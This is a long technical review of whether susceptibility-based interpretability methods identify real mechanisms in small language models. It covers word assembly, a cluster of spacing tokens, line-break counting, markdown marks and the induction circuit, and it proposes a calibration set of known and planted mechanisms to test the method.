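A component on which all heads agree cannot show which heads do the work. It could also arise without any mechanism for words. In the approximation for small disturbances of size r, the susceptibility is −½·r⁴·tr(H(K − H)), with H and K the curvatures of the average loss and of the loss on one token. Suppose a token's loss is simply more sensitive than average to any damage, by the same factor in every head, so that K = (1 + s)·H. Then

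χ = −½·r⁴·s·tr(H²)

Only s depends on the token, and each token has one value of s for the whole network. After each column is rescaled to variance 1, all the columns are identical, and a single PC with equal weights explains all the variance. The real table comes close to this. Word starts and spaces would be the tokens with a positive s, and word endings those with a negative s.

The shared direction also existed before the model arranged words along it. In Wang and colleagues' table, which combines both layers, the first PC carries 98.81% of the variance at step 900 and 95.19% at the end of training. At step 900 the pattern labels are still mixed together along this PC, and word starts and word endings move toward opposite ends over the next 8,000 steps or so. Learning about word boundaries can therefore explain at most where the tokens ended up along the direction.

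In Pythia-14M the shared direction is even stronger under plain Gaussian noise, so it does not depend on the loss shaping the samples. The clustering procedure removes this direction, so the 510 clusters are not evidence for or against word segmentation.

A cheap test would split the loss in two, as with closing brackets:

−log P(y) = −log P(type of y) − log P(y, given its type)

A token's type is either "continues the current word" or "does not". Suppose the model has read "wa" and gives a probability of 0.9 to continuing the word, and 20% of that to "vel". The loss on "vel" is 1.71, of which 0.11 comes from the type and 1.61 from the choice of piece. Covariance is linear, so the susceptibility splits into the same two parts. If the first PC reflects segmentation, the type part should produce most of the separation between word starts and word endings. The test can use the existing sampling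 method, but it must record two probabilities per token instead of one.

### How models assemble words

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found in *From Tokens to Words* that when the tokenizer splits a word, language models combine the pieces into a representation of the whole word at the position of its last piece, mostly in the early and middle layers. The models also do this for words with typos and words the researchers split artificially, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". When the researchers gave a model the internal vector from the last piece as if it were an input token, the model treated it as the complete word.

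*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a trace of the same process in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. It uses linear probes to recover the current token and its neighbours from the models' activations. At the last piece of a multi-token word or name, the probes rapidly become less accurate in the early layers, as if the network had replaced the separate pieces with a single item. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) looks for the source of the process in GPT-2's weights. It splits the first layer's attention scores into terms for position, token identity and mixtures of the two. These terms explain why the heads attend more to nearby tokens and to tokens in the same word.

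All of this is about reading a word, whereas a susceptibility is about predicting the next token. How much reading and prediction overlap varies with the position in the word.

| Token just read | What the network can assemble | Token it has to predict | Label of that token |
|---|---|---|---|
| wa | A fragment | vel | Word part |
| vel | The unfinished "wavel" | ength | Word end |
| ength | The whole word "wavelength" | " of", for example | Word start |

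Word assembly is therefore most relevant to word starts. The network predicts them at the last piece of the previous word, where the whole-word representation forms, and recognising that a word is complete is a good reason to expect a new one. When it predicts word parts and word ends, the network has only an incomplete prefix of the word.

A researcher could check the link in Pythia-14M by measuring how strongly the probes lose token information at position p − 1 and comparing that with the susceptibility vector of the token at p. The controls would place the same token at p after a word that the tokenizer had left whole. If erasure did not predict the vectors, the word-start group would have little to do with assembling word pieces.

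The closest work on predicting a word's next piece was done on the 3-million-parameter model itself. Baker and colleagues call heads 1:0 to 1:5 multigram heads, because the earlier ablation study found that removing them mainly harms predictions of common sequences, with or without gaps, such as "Wa", "vel", "ength". But this label covers nearly all of the second layer, and it doesn't explain why word pieces would form a group separate from common phrases.

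*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific mechanism for words that have already appeared in the text, in which attention heads copy whole words instead of single tokens. These heads learn to attend to the ends of multi-token words, and they work alongside the ordinary induction heads. A word piece in a repeated word may also be an induction token, so any test of the word-piece groups should first exclude words that occurred earlier in the context.

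The small model could not assemble word pieces the way larger models do, because it has two layers and no MLPs, and the published accounts describe a process that runs over many layers. Pythia-14M is a better candidate, but hardly any of its clusters consist of word pieces.

### The spacing fin

Wang and colleagues liken their UMAP plot of the susceptibility table to a serpent, and call the group of spacing tokens that juts out from it the spacing fin. About 42,000 of the 260,000 tokens in the table are spacing tokens. Those in the fin follow other spacing tokens, typically as a space after a run of spaces, while single spaces between words stay in the main body. Tokens farther out along the fin have more spacing tokens before them on average, and some at the rim have hundreds. The longest run in the sample is 665 tokens.

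The fin developed in stages in the first copy of the model. At step 900 the spacing tokens were spread evenly along the serpent. From about step 1,000 their average susceptibility fell in both layers, meaning the heads expressed them more. By step 9,000 a cluster had broken away from the body. By step 17,500 it had rejoined the body at the end where ordinary spaces lie, and by the end of training it had also joined a region of newlines. Wang and colleagues infer that the model learns to tell spacing tokens apart and count them, possibly with many heads, but say they lack a complete mechanistic explanation.

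The ordering is good evidence that the vectors vary with the length of the run, but weaker evidence of counting because of how run lengths are distributed in the paper's data. The number of spacing tokens with s others before them falls roughly exponentially as s grows. If it fell by exactly 5% at each step, a run of any length would have a 95% chance of continuing, so knowing the length would not help a model predict the next space if it already knew it was inside a run. Counting can lower the loss only where the data depart from this curve, for example because programmers indent by multiples of four.

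Three simpler mechanisms could produce the same ordering.

- **A previous-token head.** The step from the main body into the fin requires only the information that the preceding token was a space. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 carry the previous token forward, and 0:1 is also the head that responds most distinctively to spaces in code.
- **An average over recent tokens.** A head that spreads its attention over the last 20 positions outputs something like the share of them that are spaces. This rises with the length of the run and levels off at 20.
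- **Induction.** From the third space of a run onward, the pair "space, space" has occurred before, so an induction head would find it and predict another space. The written rule for induction excludes spaces, so no count of labelled tokens could have revealed this.

Induction is unlikely to fully explain the spacing fin. The fin had separated by step 9,000, but the induction heads' prefix-matching scores changed mostly between steps 9,000 and 17,500. Retraining without induction tokens altered several token groups, but Wang and Murfet do not list spacing tokens among them. Previous-token heads begin to form before step 9,000, so their timing fits the separation better.

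Some edited inputs would distinguish these explanations. Replacing one space in the middle of a long run with a letter would reset a true counter but hardly change an average over recent tokens. Long runs of dashes would test for a general response to repetition, since both induction and averaging should produce a similar ordering there. If the researchers kept their weight samples, each edit would only require computing new per-token losses on them.

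The fin also depends on the tokenizer, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The small model has to predict a long indentation one space at a time, whereas Pythia can predict a single token of the right width. Gordon and colleagues found separate clusters for indentations of 4, 6, 8, 16 and 24 spaces. Clusters C206 and C482 both consist of 24-space tokens in tables from medical papers. Longer gaps need several such tokens in a row, so one cluster may contain the first token of a gap and the other the later ones. Reading the contexts would show whether this is the case. If it is, the split would be a small version of the fin in another model.

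### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

The best-understood mechanism for counting in text was found in a study of line breaks. Plain-text documents often have lines of fixed width, and a model that continues such a document must break lines in the right places. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using attribution graphs and the geometry of the model's activations. The task is harder than it looks because the model receives tokens, not characters.

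The computation has four steps.

1. Heads in the early layers attend to the last newline and add up the lengths of the tokens since then. The result is the number of characters in the current line.
2. The model represents this number by position along a curve in a space of a few dimensions. Individual features are active over different stretches of the curve, much as place cells in an animal's brain are active at different locations. The model represents the width of earlier lines in a similar way.
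3. Other heads compare the two. Their matching matrices rotate one curve against the other, so that a head attends strongly to the previous newline when the current line is almost full. Several heads do this at different distances from the edge, and together they give the number of characters remaining.
4. The model combines the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, which lets a flat boundary separate words that fit from words that do not.

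Interventions support this account. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that encodes the character count with the typical values for another count, the newline predictions changed accordingly. They also disrupted the counting with inputs containing "@@", a marker used in code diffs. The marker draws the attention of some counting heads away from the newline, and the model then misjudges where the line should end.

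Each head contributes part of the curve, so no single head represents the count. The small model could spread a count of spaces over its heads in the same way.

The study also suggests that the small model might count characters since the last newline, rather than the spaces in a run. A program that pads a table with spaces ends each run at a fixed column, so the length of the run matters only because it correlates with the column. A researcher could test this by comparing five spaces at the start of a line with five spaces after a 30-character entry. If position along the fin follows the column, the closest known mechanism is Haiku's character count. If it follows the length of the run, the simpler mechanisms are more likely.

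### Is cluster C465 the same phenomenon?

About thirty of the Pythia-14M clusters consist of line breaks in different settings, such as after a closing brace or after the answer to a mathematics problem. Cluster C465 contains newlines in line-wrapped legal text. Gordon and colleagues connect it to a cluster of newlines in text of limited width that Michaud and colleagues found with loss gradients. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but the two methods are not independent, because both measure how the loss on a token responds to the weights.

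Feature 18262 in layer 4 of Pythia-70M, the sparse-autoencoder feature that matches C465, adds almost no evidence of character counting. It is also active on consecutive newlines in legal documents, phrases like "don't" in informal text, and hyphens in lists of dates. A feature for the number of characters in a line would not be active on all of these. The comparison also used only 30 tokens of preceding context, about two lines of legal text, which is barely enough to establish the line width.

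The cluster could exist even if the model does no counting. Most other newlines follow punctuation, while a newline in wrapped text usually follows an ordinary word in the middle of a sentence. A model that had learned only that legal documents contain newlines in mid-sentence would therefore treat these tokens differently from other newlines. The loss gives a first indication of whether the model counts. With 70-character lines of about 16 tokens, a model that knows the text is wrapped but cannot count would give the newline a probability of about 1/16 at every position, for a loss of 2.8. A model that could narrow the break down to three positions would have a loss of about 1.1. Nobody has reported the loss of Pythia-14M on C465.

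A full test could run as follows.

1. Take prose from several parts of the Pile, remove the line breaks and wrap copies of it at 40, 60 and 80 characters. Make control copies with the same average line length but with breaks at randomly chosen word boundaries.
2. Record the probability of a newline at every word boundary. In a model that counts, it peaks near the end of the line and the peak moves with the width. In a model that has learned only the usual width of legal text, the peak stays in one place.
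3. Compute susceptibility vectors for all the inserted newlines, and measure how much of their link weight in the neighbour graph goes to members of C465.
4. Find the directions in the residual stream that encode the number of characters since the last newline, remove them at the position before each newline, and compare the rise in loss on C465 with the rise on newlines after full stops.

If the random breaks join C465 as often as the regular ones, the cluster consists of mid-sentence newlines and has little to do with the mechanism in Haiku. If only the regular breaks join it and step 4 selectively damages them, that would be strong evidence for a shared phenomenon, even if Pythia-14M uses a cruder method than Haiku. A negative result in such a small model would not rule out a shared phenomenon in larger ones. Steps 1 and 2 require no susceptibilities, and a researcher could run them on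 the whole Pythia family in an afternoon.

Step 2 should include texts where the number of tokens is a poor guide to the number of characters, such as lines made of long single-token words. Haiku counts characters, but a six-layer model may only count tokens, which would work fairly well on ordinary prose and fail on these lines.

### Markdown and other formatting marks

Markdown and similar marks form clusters, but hardly any mechanisms are known for them. The asterisks that mark italics (C504) match one feature in Pythia-70M, while the underscores that mark emphasis in forum posts (C334) match none. C167, a cluster with 71 members, mixes underscores for emphasis with underscores in LaTeX subscripts and names such as "process_record". An emphasis mark must be closed but an underscore in a variable name need not be, so no single rule for closing marks could account for the whole cluster.

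The nearest known mechanism for formatting marks is bracket matching. In the 3-million-parameter model, head 1:5 helps to predict the asterisks that close bold text as well as closing brackets. The patching test for bracket type can be applied directly to beginnings such as "it is _very" and "it is *very", after which the model should predict different closing marks. Opening marks have no earlier mark to match, so nothing comparable exists for them, nor for list bullets, headings or the bars that separate table cells.

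Commas and full stops also belong to the formatting label, and most of what researchers know about them concerns how models process them as input. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that models store a summary of the sentiment so far at punctuation marks. Removing the sentiment direction from the activations reduced a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews by 76%, and nearly half of that loss came from the commas alone. The summary forms after the model has received the comma, and no published circuit covers the earlier step of predicting the comma.

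## Whether the induction result carries over to other groups

Researchers trust susceptibilities on groups without a known circuit mainly because the method worked on repeated sequences. Wang and colleagues argue in their conclusion that the visible emergence of the induction circuit validates the approach, and that the new structure for counting spaces shows it can uncover unknown mechanisms. The strength of this argument depends on what the method recovered and how much the researchers already knew when they interpreted the results.

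### The heads that researchers already knew

Hoogland and colleagues labelled heads in the 3-million-parameter model by their attention patterns before anyone computed a susceptibility. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 attend mostly to the preceding token, and head 0:5 attends mostly to the token at its own position. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 have high prefix-matching scores.

In the standard account of induction, heads like 0:1 and 0:4 record the previous token and heads like 1:6 and 1:7 use that record, but 0:5 has no role.

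In their ablation study, Wang and colleagues independently reached the same labels for the other four heads by finding the tokens whose predictions worsened most when they removed each head. For an induction head, they counted a token only if it completed a repeated sequence and the head attended most to the earlier copy of that token. They also found differences between heads of the same type. Head 1:6 matters more for repeated punctuation and special characters, as in code, and forms several thousand steps after 1:7. Head 0:1 matters most for proper nouns, and 0:4 for dates and runs of spaces. None of this work used per-token susceptibilities, so it can be used to check the token groups found with them.

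### What the second principal component recovered

In the layer-by-layer analysis by Baker and colleagues, the second component explains only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second. But this is 39% and 45%, respectively, of the variance that the first component leaves unexplained.

Its weights are positive on the previous-token, current-token and induction heads and negative on all the others. The same is true of three more copies of the model, although each copy uses different heads.

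| Copy | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Some split of this kind is inevitable. The first component weights all heads almost evenly, and every later component is orthogonal to it, so each later component must have positive weights on some heads and negative weights on others. The evidence is therefore which heads fall on each side. A random choice of three first-layer heads and two second-layer heads would have a 1 in 1,568 chance of matching the first copy exactly, and with four copies, chance is not a plausible explanation.

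The timing also fits. Wang and colleagues found that the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500, the period in which the induction heads mostly form.

Baker and colleagues say a head "expresses" a token when its susceptibility on that token is negative. The component does not show that the induction heads express repeated text in this sense. On the first component, induction tokens are on the positive side, along with word endings. In patent texts, the susceptibilities of the six other second-layer heads rise on induction tokens, and those of the induction head 1:6 rise less. An induction head therefore stands out partly because its susceptibility rises less than those of its neighbours, and an analyst who looked only for negative values could have missed 1:6.

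### How much the known answer helped

The match is less obvious in other versions of the analysis. When Wang and colleagues put both layers into one table, the second component had mostly positive weights in the first layer and mostly negative weights in the second. The previous-token and current-token heads had the largest weights in the first layer, and the induction heads had the least negative weights in the second. People who know the circuit can see it in this pattern, but others would probably see a contrast between the layers.

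Baker and colleagues' version, which uses whole-dataset susceptibilities over training, splits up the circuit. Its second component has a large positive weight on 0:1 and negative weights on heads 1:0 to 1:5. Its third has positive weights on 0:0 and 0:5 and negative weights on 0:2, 0:7, 1:6 and 1:7. Baker and colleagues point out that this separates the induction heads from the other second-layer heads, but no component groups the circuit's five heads, and 0:4 is not prominent on either the second or the third.

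Wang and colleagues also define the circuit in a way that slightly favours their result. They say that they include the current-token head along with the four heads in the standard account. If only those four count, the chance of a random match in the first copy rises from 1 in 1,568 to 1 in 261, which is still unlikely.

The current-token head has a positive weight in all four copies, so it may contribute to induction. But the component could instead separate heads that follow a simple attention rule from heads that memorise common phrases. The ablation study by Wang and colleagues gives some support for the second reading. In that study, the heads with simple rules had lower local learning coefficients (LLCs) than the heads that memorise phrases, and the LLC curves over training sorted the heads into the same types. A susceptibility approximates a rate of change of an LLC, so it could reflect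 the same distinction. To decide between the two readings, a researcher could remove 0:5 and see whether the loss rises more on induction tokens than on matched controls.

These choices weaken the induction result only a little, because the second component is the natural place to look after the shared response. They matter more for other groups, because without a known circuit, an analyst can't tell which heads are right when the pooled table and the separate tables suggest different ones.

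### Reasons to expect it to carry over

Principal component analysis receives no labels, so nothing in the calculation favoured induction. The method also tracked the mechanism across copies of the network in which different heads carried it out, which a fixed bias towards certain positions in the network could not do.

The theory is also general, since the decomposition that Gordon and colleagues use applies to any pattern in the data, not only induction. However, the theory concerns tokens, and it doesn't imply that the heads with the largest weights make the prediction. Baker and colleagues also present a principal component as a possible mixture of several patterns, so there is no guarantee of one component per mechanism. The link from a component's weights to a working circuit is an empirical finding, supported mainly by induction and more weakly by brackets.

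The same model also has heads labelled as memorising common phrases, and Baker and colleagues list separating these heads and separating the induction heads as two results. But in the second layer, both results are the same split of eight heads into two and six, so they count as one success.

### Reasons to doubt it

A token is an induction token because of its relation to earlier text, and almost any string can be one, so token identity can't easily explain why induction tokens group together. But the labels for spaces, delimiters and word starts describe the strings themselves, so for those groups token identity is the first explanation to rule out.

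Predicting a repeated token also requires the network to find a particular earlier position and copy from it, and a few heads can do both. There is no similar reason to expect a few heads to handle spaces. A method that recovers a mechanism concentrated in five heads may fail on one spread over sixteen.

Most of the other groups also come from a different grouping procedure, a different version of the sampler and a different model, Pythia-14M. None of the Pythia-14M clusters is labelled as repeated phrases, so that model has no induction result to carry over. The clustering also returns sets of tokens without identifying any attention heads. Gordon and colleagues interpret separate clusters of asterisks as a sign of distinct computational mechanisms, which goes beyond what the induction result tested.

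The results from four copies of the model show that the method recovers induction reliably in this architecture, with this tokenizer and training data. They don't show that it would recover other mechanisms, since it could fail on another mechanism in the same way in all four copies.

In an appendix on larger models, Baker and colleagues describe their result as validation that simple analysis reveals simple patterns in simple models. They do not expect principal components alone to be enough in larger networks, and they leave open whether more complex analysis will reveal more complex structure.

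### What one success implies

Suppose the method recovers a known mechanism with some fixed probability p, and it has succeeded in all n cases so far. The chance of this record is pⁿ. The lowest p that would produce it at least 5% of the time is 0.05^(1/n), which is the one-sided 95% lower bound on p. The same reasoning gives bounds for records with a failure.

| Record | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
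|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 1 of 2 | 2.5% |
| 2 of 2 | 22% |
| 4 of 4 | 47% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |

With induction as the only success, the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is 5%. Brackets raise the bound to 22% if they count as a success and lower it to 2.5% if they count as a failure, so the bound depends heavily on how a borderline case is judged. It would be a mistake to count the four copies as separate mechanisms, which would give a bound of 47%. Reaching a bound of 95% takes 59 successes without a failure.

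All these figures rely on the tested mechanisms being a fair sample of the ones of interest, which induction is not. Researchers chose induction because it was already the best understood circuit in small transformers, and it was well understood partly because it is simple, strong and concentrated in a few heads. The true rate for spaces or word pieces could therefore be lower than any figure in the table.

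The record also contains no information about false positives, where the method selects heads although no small set of heads is responsible. Suppose half of all groups have such a set, and the method finds it 90% of the time. If the method also selects heads for 10% of the groups that have none, 90% of its selections are right. That falls to 64% if it selects heads for half of those groups, and to 50%, no better than guessing, if it does so for 90% of them. The false positive rate could well be high, because every component after the first has positive weights on some heads, so the rule of selecting the heads with positive weights always produces an answer.

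### The reply that the methods are complementary

Wang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They define structure as a coherent pattern in how the parts of a network respond to the data, and they acknowledge that this differs from the usual search for circuits. Two of their most prominent structures, the response shared by every head and the spacing group, are not obviously produced by a few heads. They expect the two approaches to complement each other, with susceptibilities used to find interesting structures and circuit analysis used to work out how they operate.

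This division of labour is reasonable, and it lowers the standard for groups, which need to be right only often enough to make investigating them worthwhile. But it also means that finding a group does not yet justify giving it a mechanistic name. The same paper's abstract calls the spacing group a structure "dedicated to counting space tokens", which is a claim about a mechanism.

They explain their notion of structure by analogy with genetics. Biologists expose cells to drugs or other conditions, measure the activity of thousands of genes, and group genes whose activity rises and falls together into modules. They then infer the role of an unfamiliar gene from the known genes in its module, a practice called guilt by association. In the analogy, heads correspond to genes and tokens in context to cells. Heads that respond together should have a common function, as the induction heads do.

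### Guilt by association in genetics

Geneticists have tested this kind of inference for two decades. In *Systematic survey reveals general applicability of "guilt-by-association" within gene coexpression networks*, Wolfe, Kohane and Butte (2005) examined a large collection of data on gene activity and judged the inference broadly applicable, but later work is much less favourable.

The usual check of a gene network (a list of links between genes that interact or vary together) resembles the induction result. Researchers hide some of the genes' known functions and see whether they can recover them from the genes' neighbours. *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis* (Gillis and Pavlidis, 2011) found that good predictions are possible from data without information about which gene interacts with which. Some genes have many functions and many links, so an algorithm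 that assigns every function to well-connected genes is often right.

*"Guilt by Association" Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule* (Gillis and Pavlidis, 2012) examines which links a gene network depends on to recover known gene functions. Gillis and Pavlidis matched the score of a mouse network of 4.5 million links using only 23 links among 45 genes, chosen because the linked genes had the most functions in common. In yeast, they removed each of 72,481 links in turn and retested the network on 1,746 functions. On average, the single most important link accounted for 39% of the score for a function. They conclude that recovering known functions is a useless guide to the quality of new predictions unless researchers first show that the score does not depend on one link.

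Most of the evidence for the susceptibilities method comes from one case, induction. Without it, the known answers to check the method against include little more than brackets. Recovering induction again in a fifth copy of the model would add almost no support for the group of space tokens.

The main exception was protein complexes, which are groups of proteins that physically bind together. Their genes are densely linked to one another. For 91 such functions in yeast, the average score was 0.33, which is extremely high for these networks. But Gillis and Pavlidis warn that success on complexes does not show how well the method works for other functions, or even for genes that interact with a complex without belonging to it.

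The induction circuit is more like a protein complex than a typical gene function. It has a few parts that work directly together, with the second-layer heads using the output of the previous-token heads. If the analogy with genetics holds, it suggests that the method should succeed in cases like induction, but that this success shouldn't be generalized to diffuse groups like spaces.

The analogy also suggests a baseline. Gillis and Pavlidis observe that an algorithm could do surprisingly well by assuming that the much-studied gene P53 is involved in every process. Head 0:1 may have a similar role in the 3-million-parameter model. It belongs to the induction circuit, responds most distinctively to spaces in code and matters for proper nouns, so an analyst who named it for every group would often be partly right. Geneticists now measure this effect. *State of the interactomes* (2024), for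 example, scores each network against a ranking of genes by their number of links alone. The equivalent here would be to rank heads by how much damage removing them does on average across all tokens, then test whether a group's susceptibilities identify the responsible heads any better.

The comparison with gene networks is limited because they combine results from many laboratories, which study some genes more than others, while the susceptibility table comes from one procedure applied equally to every head. The small model also has only 16 heads, compared with about 20,000 genes in a mouse. A researcher can remove every head and every pair of heads, so a wrong guess is easy to detect. But nobody appears to have run these tests for spaces and word pieces.

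### A calibration set

Applying the method to many cases with known answers would give a direct estimate of how often it is right. The set needs to include natural circuits, mechanisms that researchers have planted, and cases with no mechanism, where the right answer is that no head is responsible. Small models already provide many of the natural circuits.

| Known behaviour | Model | Susceptibilities already computed? |
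|---|---|---|
| Induction | 3M model, four copies | Yes |
| Closing simple and nested brackets | 3M model | Yes |
| Word pairs such as "neither … nor" | 3M model | Yes |
| Subject–verb agreement | Pythia-70M | Yes |
| Choosing a bracket type or a pronoun | Decomposed 67M model | No |
| Nested brackets | Pythia-1B | No |
| Choosing between two names | GPT-2 Small | No |

The existing tables may contain too few examples of some of these behaviours, in which case a researcher would need vectors for additional tokens.

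The bracket cases in the small model can test whether a method makes fine distinctions. Wang and colleagues found that removing head 1:5 sharply raised the loss on made-up sentences with parentheses. When they changed only what 1:5 receives from the first-layer heads that memorise phrases, the loss at the end of training rose on nested parentheses but changed little on unnested ones. The same closing token therefore depends on different heads in the two cases, and a good method should name 1:5 for both and the first-layer heads only for the nested case.

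Researchers could also use GPT-2 Small to test whether the method gets the signs of susceptibilities right. The model's best-known circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Baker and colleagues point out that some heads in this circuit raise the probability of the name and others lower it. The susceptibilities of these two kinds of head should have opposite signs relative to controls. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, far fewer than the largest models for which researchers have already computed susceptibilities.

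Natural circuits cannot make up the whole set, because the known ones tend to be those that were easy to find. Planted mechanisms can supply the rest, since the person who plants one decides how it works.

1. Freeze all the weights of the trained 3M model and add a new head to its second layer.
2. Invent a rule that the text does not otherwise follow, such as "once the rare word A has appeared, the rare word B follows every full stop".
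3. Train only the new head on text that follows the rule. No other head can learn the rule, so the responsible head is known.
4. Compute susceptibilities for all 17 heads on the occurrences of B, and check whether the new head stands out.
5. Repeat with four new heads and a limit on the size of each one's output, so that no single head can apply the rule alone.
6. Repeat again by retraining an existing head that already has other jobs, because a head with only one job may be unrealistically easy to detect.

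Steps 4 and 5 would show how well the method works on concentrated and spread-out mechanisms when everything else is similar. This comparison is the most relevant for spaces, where the main worry is that no small set of heads is responsible.

Cases without a mechanism are the easiest to collect. The 3M model has no induction heads at step 900, and when Wang and Murfet retrained models with induction tokens masked, the models almost entirely failed to form them. A one-layer model cannot contain the two-step circuit, and the ablation study by Wang and colleagues already used a one-layer model. In each of these cases, the method should identify no heads as responsible for completing repeated phrases.

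Another case requires new data, made by inserting a rare word at random positions in the training text. Nothing in the context predicts the word, but its occurrences may still form a tight cluster because they are all the same token. Any heads the method identifies for that cluster are false positives.

The test would be informative only if the rules were fixed in advance. They would have to specify which table to use, how to choose a component or score, how many heads to name, and when to answer "none". The analyst who applies the rules should not know which circuit, if any, each case contains. The score should be the number of correct heads within each layer, compared with the baseline that ranks heads by average damage.

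Testing ten mechanisms and ten cases without one would be a good start, but even a perfect score would leave considerable uncertainty. Ten successes in ten would put the success rate above 74%, and no false positives in ten would put the false positive rate below 26%, each with 95% confidence. If half of all groups have a concentrated mechanism, 74% of the method's proposals would be right at these bounds. The test cases should therefore include some like each group of interest. Results for relational patterns, string classes and spread-out mechanisms should be reported separately, because a combined rate could hide a complete failure on one type.

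The compute needed is manageable for the small model. Baker and colleagues used 16 A100 GPUs for 50 hours each to compute the per-token susceptibilities of all four copies on all their datasets, or 200 GPU-hours per copy. Ten planted variants would take about 2,000 GPU-hours at that rate, and fewer if the researcher sampled only the tokens each case requires.
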